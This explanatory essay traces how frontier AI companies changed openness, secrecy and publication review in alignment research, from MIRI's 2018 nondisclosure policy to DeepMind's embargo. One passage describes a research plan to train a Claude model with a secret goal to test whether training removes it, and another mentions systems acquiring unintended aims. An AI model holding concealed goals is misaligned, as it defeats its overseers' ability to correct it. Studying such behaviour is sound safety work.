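# How the rise of commercial AI labs changed openness and collaboration among alignment researchers

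## Who did alignment research before the large companies, and who does it now?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their makers or users intend, especially systems more capable than people. It began around 2000 in one small nonprofit, and over the next fifteen years it spread to a few university groups and two web forums. Today many alignment researchers work for companies that sell AI and compete for customers, investors and staff.

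Safety research includes alignment, testing models for dangerous abilities (such as helping someone make a biological weapon), and preventing misuse. Capabilities research makes AI systems more able, whatever goals those systems pursue. Frontier companies, also called labs, train the most capable models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Independent safety organisations do safety research or testing outside those companies.

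Researchers disagree about what alignment covers. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, traced the phrase "AI alignment" to about 2016 and found three meanings in use. Some researchers call a model aligned if it reliably does the task it is given. Others ask whether a deployed system worsens social ills such as discrimination. The people who coined the phrase were worried that future systems might take control away from humans. These meanings can conflict. A chatbot that invents fewer facts is better aligned in the task sense, but someone who fears a takeover may see only a more competent system whose aims are as uncertain as before.

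In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Paul Christiano offered a narrow definition, under which an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants, even if it fails. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes alignment more broadly as meeting intended behaviour, goals and values, and adds that current work leans towards behaviour. This is unsurprising, since anyone can measure how today's products behave, while the goals of future systems are a matter for theory.

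There is also a case for separating alignment from safety, since a system can do exactly what its designers meant and still hurt people. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that conflating the two lets developers present "it works as intended" as a safety measure. The distinction is useful for anyone certifying a product, but most of the researchers and companies in this history call alignment a kind of safety work, and their usage is hard to avoid.

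Alignment research also overlaps with capabilities research. Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses human judgements of the chatbots' answers. Alignment researchers helped develop the method to get models to do what people want. In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Gleave (2025), who founded the nonprofit FAR.AI, pointed out that no law requires the method, but everyone uses it because a company that skipped it would have a worse product. Gleave meant this as a model for other safety techniques. An alignment result that improves products can also be worth money to a competitor.

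### The early community

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many prominent researchers credit his essays and a very long Harry Potter fan fiction with drawing them into the field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, two years after publishing his thought experiment about a machine that turns everything into paperclips. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley in 2016.

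Alignment research used to be a tiny field. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) used a model to estimate that about 50 people worked in it full-time in 2015. A reader who had been around then replied that they would have guessed 30 at most, and McAleese conceded that the model's estimates were too high for the early years.

Mainstream academics mostly stayed out of alignment research. Until quite recently, most of them dismissed it as "very fringe", David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer. So the community set up its own places to publish. Many alignment researchers made LessWrong, a public forum for people interested in reasoning well, their meeting place. The AI Alignment Forum is a more selective offshoot. Even professional alignment researchers have to earn the trust of existing members before they can join, for instance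 by first posting good alignment work on LessWrong.

People often posted unfinished work there, as MIRI's review of its own work in 2018 shows. Evan Hubinger, then a MIRI intern, had written a paper with four co-authors on how a trained system might end up with aims its training did not intend, and they were posting it on the Alignment Forum in instalments before releasing the full version. A summer programme that MIRI ran with a partner organisation ended in a "blogathon", in which participants wrote up whatever they had. MIRI's interns held a joint research workshop with the interns from Russell's centre. Yudkowsky's criticisms of a proposal by Christiano, then at OpenAI, appeared on LessWrong, where others could follow the argument. MIRI's research lead had also publicly predicted how much progress each line of work would make that year, and then graded the published results, most of which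 scored lower than predicted.

Alignment research was not fully open even then. MIRI had just adopted a policy of keeping results internal unless someone decided to release them, and more of its 2018 work stayed private than its research lead had expected. Work that was posted openly did not necessarily reach other scientists, and the researchers who posted it did not always much want it to. Krueger wrote in 2023 that one common reason researchers outside academia gave for avoiding the usual machine-learning conferences was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

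Two of the three founding institutions have since left technical research. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the Future of Humanity Institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and then decided not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024 (404 Media, *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*, 2024). In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) called the final report an epitaph. The institute attributed its trouble to university administration, so the AI companies may not explain every change in the field. According to McAleese, MIRI closed its technical programme in 2024 and has been an advocacy organisation since then.

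### The companies arrive

DeepMind began in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In those years it gave researchers freedom to work on subjects like alignment, with more money and time than a university could offer. Elon Musk and Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015, partly in response to Google's purchase, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* Both companies had alignment researchers within a few years. At first, these researchers were somewhat sheltered from commercial pressure. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that there was still room for research without a commercial use even as the commercial side was starting up.

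OpenAI started as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm and took a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. In 2021 seven former employees, unhappy with its leadership on safety among other things, founded Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Over most of the following year, OpenAI grew from 375 employees to 770 and Anthropic from 85 to 300, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. In 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike and promised a fifth of its computing power to safety research. Within a year the company had dissolved the team, and both leaders had left.

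Anthropic had 5,300 staff at the end of September 2026, more than five times the 940 or so it had when 2024 ended. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) takes both figures from the company's stock-market filing. Even if everyone doing alignment research in 2021 had joined Anthropic, they would now be a small minority of its staff.

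### Where the researchers work now

The best breakdown by employer is still McAleese's from September 2025. McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full time on technical safety research, twice the estimate for 2022, and another 500 on policy, advocacy and similar work. Of the technical group, 90 people, or about one in seven, worked at four companies: Anthropic (40), Google DeepMind (30), OpenAI (15) and Meta (5). Roughly 130 were in university groups. The largest single employer on the list was the UK government's AI Security Institute, with 50. Nearly everyone else, some 330 people, worked at nonprofits, training programmes and start-ups, including METR (31) and Apollo Research (19).

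According to these figures, the companies employ far less than half of the field, but the company numbers are the least reliable in the table. McAleese worked from team pages, LinkedIn and published research, and described the final figures as intuitive guesses. One reader thought Google DeepMind's team was already above 40. Another was surprised that the Anthropic and DeepMind entries were so low, and McAleese agreed that they might be underestimates.

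A column carried by Mint in early 2026 gives a much higher count. The business-intelligence firm Glass.ai searched public profiles and found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Of the 373, 119 were at Anthropic. Glass.ai included security staff, people who protect users' mental health and fellows on temporary contracts, so many of those counted would not be alignment researchers by any definition. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all said the estimate was too low but declined to provide a better one.

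Adding the 373 to McAleese's figures for everybody outside those companies would put the companies' share at about two-fifths of the total. That sum mixes a broad definition with a narrow one, so it only shows how uncertain the share is. The companies' share of safety researchers could be 15 per cent or 40 per cent, and the only people who know the figure have not disclosed it.

A headcount also doesn't show that company researchers can work with leading models. Five years after the MIRI internship, Hubinger was at Anthropic, planning to train a version of its model Claude with a secret goal (to say "paperclip" as often as possible) and then see whether standard training would remove it. Hubinger could write in 2018 about how such a thing might happen, but making it happen in a leading model required working for a company that owned one. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy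 humanity* describes the meeting at which the alignment team discussed the plan.

### Why the work moved

The cost of computing is the most obvious reason for the shift to large companies. Less than a decade ago, a university could train a language model on a handful of graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing. By 2025, a frontier model needed more than 100,000 of them and hundreds of millions of dollars, Transformer reports. MIRI spent $3.75 million in all of 2018. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). At that rate, it spent as much as MIRI's 2018 total in under two hours. Much of that computing runs Claude for paying customers, so the figure doesn't measure Anthropic's research budget. But researchers who need a small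 fraction of that computing have few other places to get it.

Outsiders can pay to use the strongest models, but in general they cannot retrain them or look inside them. Anthropic's founders made it a principle that safety work requires building advanced models as well as theorising about them. Gleave recalled that a few years ago public papers described all the core methods for training language models, whereas now even the size of the leading models is a trade secret. Krueger said many researchers feel they have to be in industry to work on the best systems.

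It is less clear how far this is true. Some company employees told Transformer that they had little more access than academics. Anyone can also download and modify an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters are public. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best of these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Outsiders can run an experiment like Hubinger's on an open-weight model, but they cannot check whether the result holds for the system a company is about to release, or see how that system was developed.

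The average doctoral student in computer science earns about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026) reports that Anthropic's personnel costs came to $1.711 billion in one recent quarter, or more than $322,000 per employee, nearly two-thirds of it in stock. That total includes payroll taxes and benefits, so it overstates what employees take home. The pay gap already affected nonprofits in 2018, when MIRI used some of its extra donations to raise the salaries of staff who were earning well below market rates.

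Slow academic publishing also drove people away from universities. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". A six-year doctorate looks absurd to someone who expects human-level AI within two years. These delays gave people a reason to leave for anywhere faster, but they don't explain why anyone would choose a company in particular, since the nonprofits Apollo Research and Redwood Research benefited too. Safety still attracts students at universities. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of models at Harvard, called it a "super, super hot topic" among them.

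### What fragmentation can mean

People who say that this community has fragmented may have any of four things in mind.

1. Less information passes between groups. A result that its author would once have put on a forum half-finished now stays inside a company, or comes out late and without the details.
2. There is less joint work. Researchers at different employers stop writing papers together, though they may go on reading everything the others publish.
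3. Researchers depend on rivals. Their salaries, shares, grants or access to models come from organisations that are competing with one another, whatever the researchers themselves think of their colleagues across town.
4. Strategies are opposed. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters stood outside its headquarters demanding a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI, and one of them was a former Anthropic researcher, as Nolan reported.

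The publication Transformer describes a San Francisco Bay Area in which nearly every safety researcher has close friends, former colleagues or partners at a frontier company. METR, which tests these companies' models, has a founder and several researchers who used to work at them. With such close ties, researchers may share a good deal of information privately while becoming more dependent on the companies, and two people may write a paper together while disagreeing about whether one of their employers should exist.

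The evidence is much better for some of these than for others. Papers list their authors, so anyone can count joint work. Salaries, grants and shareholdings are at least partly documented, and people who disagree about strategy tend to do so publicly because they want to persuade others. Withheld information is harder to measure because nobody outside a company can count the papers it did not release, and there is no record of what researchers used to tell each other in conversation. Claims that researchers share less than they used to therefore depend on company rules and the accounts of current and former staff, and need more caution than claims about who writes papers with whom.

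## Did secrecy in alignment research begin with the companies?

Some alignment researchers withheld results before any company asked them to. In November 2018 MIRI, a nonprofit with no product to protect, announced that it would keep most of its research internal. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described it as the first such group to stop openly publishing all of its findings. OpenAI, then also a nonprofit, had warned earlier that year that it expected to publish less over time.

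MIRI had been nervous about its own results for a while. Anna Salamon, a board member, recalled that the group "tried paranoidly" to make sure a result called logical induction was harmless before releasing it. Logical induction is a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved, and Salamon said it involved no practical engineering. MIRI had taken similar care over an earlier theory of how a rational agent should make decisions.

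### What MIRI decided in 2018

MIRI's new policy, which it called "nondisclosed-by-default", was to keep results private unless it had a reason to release them, usually a particular benefit to safety. Most AI researchers, by contrast, publish by default, posting a paper online as soon as it is ready.

The policy mainly affected research that MIRI had begun in 2017. Nearly all modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers a little at a time to reduce its errors. People struggle to interpret the resulting systems, so MIRI was looking for a different foundation that people could understand and steer from the outset. Nate Soares, then its executive director, called the aim "deconfusion", which meant becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense.

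The simplest reason Soares gave for secrecy was lack of time. MIRI believed that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and wanted to understand alignment before anybody built it. Explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders takes time away from developing new ones. Soares mentioned having solved the original version of a problem from MIRI's 2014 agenda, and promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually."

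Soares also doubted that outsiders were missing much. He thought MIRI was still at the stage Michael Faraday had reached when he filled hundreds of pages of laboratory notes with what he learned about electromagnetism, which James Clerk Maxwell later expressed in three lines of mathematics. Most scientists could safely skip the notes and wait for Maxwell's equations. Soares had also found that people who read MIRI's papers often misunderstood what they were for. A few researchers elsewhere were working on the same problems and might have wanted MIRI's notes anyway, and Soares conceded that the policy would make it harder to collaborate with them.

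Another reason was capability spillover, where a published safety result helps people trying to make AI more powerful. Soares used two pieces of mathematics to explain why spillover is hard to predict.

The first was interval arithmetic. Computers round numbers off, and the errors can build up. In interval arithmetic, each operation takes and returns a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. For a number between 4 and 9, the square-root operation returns the bounds 2 and 3. This guarantees that the error is no larger than the user thinks, but it does not make the calculation any faster, so whoever discovered it could publish it without any risk of speeding up the matrix multiplications that AI runs on.

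The second was probability theory. The people who developed machine learning relied on probability and statistics at every stage, and researchers still use them to think about their algorithms. Probability theory alone cannot pick out the cats in a set of photographs, and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking about it much. Nobody working out the odds of dice games in the seventeenth century could have predicted its role in machine learning.

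Soares argued that MIRI should spread its theory of alignment as widely as possible if the theory was like interval arithmetic, but that publishing it might hasten the systems MIRI feared if it was more like probability theory. Someone who has just had an insight can't tell which kind it is, and may not find out for five or ten years. Soares therefore concluded that MIRI should be slow to release results, and that the delays might be very long.

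This argument depends on how far away powerful AI is. Soares acknowledged that if deep learning was already about to produce it, capabilities researchers would have little time to exploit new foundations, and spillover would matter less. People at MIRI disagreed about the timing, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if AI came soon. Since then, AI has advanced a great deal through gradient descent, without the foundations MIRI was looking for. By MIRI's reasoning, the risk of spillover from this work was probably smaller than MIRI had feared.

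MIRI's most unusual reason for the new policy was that secrecy could help its researchers think. Soares and others there had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose possible effects on capabilities they hadn't yet thought through. At retreats where everyone knew that nothing would leave the room, people reported that they thought more freely and brainstormed more widely. The new policy let researchers share an idea with colleagues and put off asking whether it was dangerous until somebody wanted to publish it. This is a plausible account of how caution can inhibit people, but MIRI relied on what its researchers said about their own thinking and did not compare what they produced in closed rooms with what they produced in open ones.

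MIRI was frank about what the policy would cost:

- Recruiting would be harder, because fewer outsiders would get the chance to try working with MIRI.
- Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without its ideas, and might waste time rediscovering them.
- Visitors and distant colleagues would give less feedback.
- Donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved their money.
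- Keeping secrets would take some administration and cause some social friction.

MIRI planned to work on the recruiting problem and was not very worried about slowing other people down. It expected to suffer the other drawbacks more or less in full, but still predicted that secrecy would, on balance, speed up its research significantly.

### How outsiders reacted

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful if only because other researchers would learn what happens when an AI research organisation takes it.

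Commenters on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), which shared the announcement on LessWrong, were fairly sympathetic. Ben Pace thought secrecy was a very bad strategy for building a field, but sensible for a group that cared only about research progress. David Manheim recognised the problem from biosecurity, where experts avoid publicly discussing how to prevent certain attacks in case they give someone ideas. He added that keeping what you think about separate from what you discuss has a real downside.

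Younger researchers stood to lose the most. Donald Hobson pointed out that a bright student who might join MIRI in five years would prepare by reading whatever MIRI was publishing now, and that even rough work would help. Another commenter, planning a dissertation on limiting an AI's impact on the world, worried about spending years duplicating insights that MIRI already had but had not published. Both accepted that some secrecy might be justified.

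In the same thread, John Maxwell argued that MIRI was confusing itself by using the word "optimization" to mean both finding the best value of a mathematical function and reshaping the world to suit an agent's preferences. Whether or not Maxwell was right, MIRI would get less of this kind of feedback, since people cannot correct work they have not seen.

### What became of the research

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. They lost hope partly because they were moving too slowly. Soares was unsure whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed. Some of the staff left.

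MIRI had predicted that secrecy would make its research faster. It is unclear whether secrecy caused the research to fail, because ambitious theoretical projects often fail in the open too, and nobody can rerun this one in public. The most useful account is from Abram Demski, who was on the theoretical research team that MIRI eliminated in 2024. Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that secret research is significantly slower because it lacks the feedback loops of public research. Demski also found it hard to see how secret work would ever do any good. People at MIRI had always assumed that something would happen if they came up with something good enough, but Demski never learned what. This is one person's impression, written shortly after losing a job there, and Demski still thought that some dangerous capabilities work should stay secret.

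MIRI never stopped sharing research completely. In 2020 Hubinger, by then on its staff, published a comparison of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI. Stuart Armstrong, a MIRI research associate based at Oxford, worked on a paper with three DeepMind researchers. But MIRI kept most of its other research private by default too, and it warned readers that its public work was not representative of the whole.

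The funding shortage that MIRI had predicted did not happen. In 2020 it spent slightly more than $7.4 million, about twice its total for 2018. By December 2020 it had received about $6.4 million for the year, more than two-thirds of it from one foundation, Open Philanthropy, and it did not hold a formal fundraiser. MIRI (2024) explained that large gifts in 2020 and 2021, together with less ambitious research plans, meant it had not needed to raise money for years. An organisation with a few generous donors can evidently keep its research secret and still be funded, though one that relied on thousands of small donors might have found this harder.

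Soares insisted in 2018 that when MIRI said it was doing alignment research, it did not mean outreach. MIRI (2025) wrote that its main focus was technical research until about 2022, and that it had since turned to warning about the race to build superintelligent AI. Soares and Yudkowsky published a bestselling book on the subject in 2025. MIRI's communications and governance teams both work towards international coordination to stop that race, and MIRI has started a channel for AI news and analysis.

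In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser since 2019. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $1.8 million from individual supporters, or $3.4 million with matching donations. MIRI called this its strongest fundraising outcome ever, although it had hoped for $6 million. The public was also far more interested in AI by then, so openness can't fully explain the result.

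### OpenAI's Charter and GPT-2

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that it published most of its AI research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important.

OpenAI and MIRI therefore planned to hold back different things. MIRI kept alignment research private in case it helped capabilities, whereas OpenAI expected to publish less in general but share more of its safety research. An organisation could follow the Charter and still publish all of its alignment results.

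OpenAI invoked the passage less than a year later, when it announced GPT-2, an early predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. GPT-2 was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet, and on familiar subjects it produced a reasonable passage about half the time. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and fake social media posts as possible abuses of such a system. OpenAI released a much smaller version and a technical paper, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other groups could reproduce the model, but hoped to give people time to discuss what such systems would mean.

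OpenAI then adopted what it called staged release. In May it published a version about a quarter of the full size and shared larger ones with selected partners. Solaiman and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the gaps between releases were meant to allow time to analyse risks and benefits. Nine months after the original announcement, OpenAI had released every version, including the full model.

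By the time OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, the company had some evidence about the risks. Researchers at Cornell found that people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10 on average, only slightly above the 6.72 for the next largest version. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for any of four ideologies. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Other developers had already released larger models.

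The original decision had "rankled many in the AI community", according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, because nobody was supposed to be able to replicate the results without the code and training details. But two graduate students at Brown University with no background in language modelling did so in August, and OpenAI knew of five other groups that had reproduced the complete model. Some of those groups also chose to release their versions in stages, which suggests that OpenAI had persuaded at least a few people.

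The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* also defended withholding GPT-2, arguing that AI research could not progress sustainably unless developers considered how people might misuse what they released. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) made the case for release because that side had received little thoughtful attention, but it left open what OpenAI should have done.

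Seven years later, in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced in retrospect, but credited it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", the strategy of releasing successive systems and learning from how they interact with the world. That strategy concerns products, and none of the five principles Altman set out for OpenAI's work deals with publishing research.

### Conjecture's policy

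In its written policy, Conjecture, an alignment start-up, took secrecy further than either of them. An infohazard is true information whose spread could cause harm, but Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covered only information that could help others build powerful AI sooner. The policy assigned each project one of three levels: secret, private or public. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project. Conjecture could share a private project with particular groups, such as the staff of Redwood Research, and could discuss a public project with anyone.

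Conjecture justified this partly with arithmetic. If 30 people each have a 99 per cent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, and they act independently, the chance that all 30 succeed is about 74 per cent. It drops to 21 per cent if each person is 95 per cent reliable, and to 4 per cent at 90 per cent. So Conjecture told even its own staff about secret projects only if they needed to know. It asked them to sign nondisclosure agreements and said it would dismiss anyone, including its leaders, who leaked on purpose.

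At Conjecture, starting a project in secret was much easier than making one public. Anyone could ask for a project to begin in secret, and Connor Leahy, who ran the company, needed a good argument to refuse. A private project could become public only if every member agreed and they persuaded a strong majority of a group of trusted outsiders. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky, Christiano and Hubinger for that group.

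Conjecture had a higher opinion of half-formed ideas than MIRI did. It described 99 per cent of ideas as "brain food", whose whole value lies in sharing them. It also hoped that written rules would help organisations cooperate, since two groups can talk more freely when both know what they may repeat and to whom. It published its policy so that others could hold the company to account. The policy explicitly excluded information that was merely bad for the company's reputation.

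### Was safety a cover for commercial secrecy?

Commercial advantage cannot explain MIRI's policy, because MIRI had nothing to sell. Safety and commercial motives are harder to separate at a company. Conjecture's first example of an information hazard was code that trains networks faster, and its list even included revealing its interest in using a published technique for that purpose. Any AI company would want to hide the same things from its competitors.

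OpenAI particularly needed a good reason to publish less. According to the Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*, its original purpose was to benefit society by making its findings public and royalty-free. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI the year GPT-2 was released, and its investment had passed $13 billion by 2024. An organisation in that position could find a safety argument very convenient.

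The safety argument was convenient for OpenAI, but the documents don't show that it used the argument to hide a commercial motive, and the early record doesn't fit that suspicion very well. OpenAI wrote the Charter passage before it had a for-profit arm, so it had the argument before it had investors to satisfy. It also released GPT-2 in full in the same year it took Microsoft's money, when a purely commercial organisation might have kept the model and charged for it.

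The best evidence would be records of why a company withheld particular results. If reviewers wrote privately that a paper would help a competitor and the company then cited safety in public, that would settle the question of motive for that paper. Without such records, the pattern of what a company withholds could still help show its motive. A company worried about danger has little reason to withhold a finding that is only embarrassing, or a safety method that doesn't help capabilities researchers.

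Whom the company told would also matter. MIRI wanted to keep the option of sharing findings with other closed safety groups, and Conjecture wrote that option into its rules. A company that feared only misuse or capability spillover could also share findings with careful researchers at a rival, while one protecting its market position would exclude those researchers first.

The timing of a release is less informative about why a model was withheld. Once several other groups have reproduced a model, keeping it secret no longer prevents much harm or protects much of an advantage. GPT-2's eventual release is therefore roughly what we would expect whether OpenAI withheld it to prevent harm or to protect an advantage.

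Companies might not have needed the safety argument to justify secrecy. Firms in every industry keep trade secrets, usually without claiming to protect humanity. The argument would have mattered most to people who expected openness, such as researchers who had joined OpenAI because it published its work. Showing that it changed anything would require finding employees who accepted limits on publication for safety reasons but would have fought the same limits if management had given commercial reasons.

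## What happens to a safety paper inside an AI company?

An academic can post a finished paper online the same day, but a researcher at a frontier company first needs the company's approval, through a process called publication review. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's version was an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff, who searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most of the comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look.

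The company can release the paper, delay it or block it. It can also press for changes, which readers of the published version cannot detect. Carlini (2025), in *Career Update*, gave publication rules as the main reason for leaving Google DeepMind after seven years at Google researching the security of AI systems. Carlini wanted scientists to write papers for other scientists, without "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief".

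### Projects that nobody starts

Review can affect research long before there is a paper. The former OpenAI employee said that it "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on", because few people want to spend time on something they expect never to publish. If a researcher's goal is to publish and they think a study has a one in two chance of approval, its results would have to be twice as valuable to make it as worthwhile as an equally long study that is sure to be approved. When people give up at this stage, no reviewer ever sees a paper, and the company can truthfully say that it didn't block one.

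Some subjects are harder to publish on than others. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI will be faced a "much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post based partly on conversations with company staff, quotes a former OpenAI policy researcher who found it much harder to publish a problem without a solution. This is a difficulty for alignment research, where people often find a problem years before anyone has a solution. For example, Hubinger's early paper on how a system might acquire unintended aims was mostly about a problem.

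Incentives also affect what safety researchers work on. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, reported never having met resistance when publishing work that draws attention to extreme risks such as human extinction. Gao thought the bigger obstacle was that OpenAI gave people little incentive to work on those risks. It rewarded them more for getting safety measures into products than for writing papers, and it favored safety work that also made models more capable. These incentives would have given an ambitious employee reasons to avoid long-term alignment research even without review.

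### Google DeepMind's six-month embargo

The most detailed account of a company's rules comes from the Financial Times, which reported on 1 April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind had begun to delay "strategic" papers on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, by six months, and researchers needed approval from several people to publish. According to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), three former scientists said the company was reluctant to release studies that might help competitors or make its Gemini model look worse than rivals such as GPT-4.

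DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so its teams could keep contributing to the wider research community. The reply defended the changes but did not rebut the newspaper's main point.

The embargo was not aimed at alignment research in particular, and it is unclear how many alignment papers DeepMind considered strategic. But *On closed-door AI safety research* notes that the former scientists also described caution about papers that reflected badly on Gemini's safety. That caution has more to do with reputation than with danger, and it is relevant to safety researchers because much of their work is finding faults in models.

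During a six-month embargo, competitors may also work out the technique themselves, and Google may replace the model the paper discusses.

Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* highlights another claim from the same report, that DeepMind had also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. One such paper concerned ChatGPT, though whether DeepMind blocked it is disputed. If it did, rivalry alone is a poor explanation, since a company that only wanted to beat OpenAI would want OpenAI's flaws published. DeepMind may have wanted to avoid a feud in which each company publicised the other's failings. Security researchers also commonly give the owner of a faulty system time to fix it before they publish, which protects users.

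Carlini published a signed account four weeks before the newspaper's. Carlini wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years, and blamed DeepMind's leadership while praising colleagues and immediate managers. From outside, Carlini wrote, it might look as if "I've been publishing just fine", but the papers had come out only because Carlini was willing to force them through regardless of the rules. A long list of publications can evidently hide how hard it was to get them approved, and less stubborn colleagues may have given up. Carlini chose not to make the specific complaints public, so outsiders can't judge whether the reviewers had valid objections to any particular paper.

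DeepMind was concerned about its reputation before the embargo. Marcus Hutter, a senior researcher there who also held a university post in Australia, once wrote a paper with Oxford researchers arguing that AI could feasibly wipe out humanity. The paper appeared in a peer-reviewed magazine, and DeepMind distanced itself from it, according to Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper*. Hutter could publish under his university's name, but most company researchers have no second employer that would let them do the same.

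DeepMind was also late with a safety document that it had promised to governments. It released a public "preview" of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model and published a six-page model card, a document describing a model and how its developer tested it, three weeks later. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that the lawmakers called the delay a "failure to honour" a commitment the company had made at an international summit, and complained that the card gave no substantive detail about outside testing. The dates are public, so this case doesn't depend on an anonymous source, but they don't show why the card was late. The company may have been rushing to release the product and not finished the paperwork.

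Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that the new publication rules marked "the end of an era of openness and collaboration". She doubted that DeepMind would now release something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes, as readily. But the reported embargo was for generative AI, and AlphaFold is a tool for biologists.

Whether the rules drove people away is less clear. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that, according to the data firm Zeki, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. A quarter of those who left in the most recent year went to Anthropic. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, but it also coincided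 with many other changes. Current and former staff told Nolan about large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, and the appeal of pre-IPO shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Zeki's figures also cover researchers and engineers of every kind, very few of whom work on alignment.

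### What OpenAI's staff say

OpenAI had stopped describing its best models in full by March 2023. Its technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. OpenAI published a long document about the model's risks at the same time. This combination was roughly what its Charter had led people to expect.

Staff have since given different accounts of how much safety research OpenAI publishes. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people there were developing safety systems but most of this work stayed unpublished, and that OpenAI "really should do more to get it out there". Gao replied in a forum discussion that OpenAI published most of its research on extreme risks.

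French-Owen and Gao could both be right. French-Owen was describing safety work in general, and had seen more attention to hate speech, self-harm and the misuse of chatbots to make biological weapons than to AI systems seeking power. Gao said that the unpublished work was usually of this practical kind, and that there wasn't much research on extreme risks to publish. A company could therefore publish most of its research on extreme risks and still release only a few papers.

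Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, joined the discussion and said he had met resistance to publishing research on extreme risks in "a few different projects and contexts". Gao then conceded that OpenAI had probably blocked such work in a number of cases, and that Gao was unusually lucky and unusually willing to ignore incentives. Their accounts differed mainly in what had happened to them personally.

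How a paper is handled may also depend on the team and the year. The former policy researcher thought publishing had become harder over the past few years, with more requirements to meet. A former member of the technical staff said that the Superalignment team had mostly been free to publish, but OpenAI dissolved that team in 2024. The same person said that breakthroughs tend to spread informally anyway. Informal sharing is not much use to people who don't know the right researchers in San Francisco, such as a doctoral student in Warsaw.

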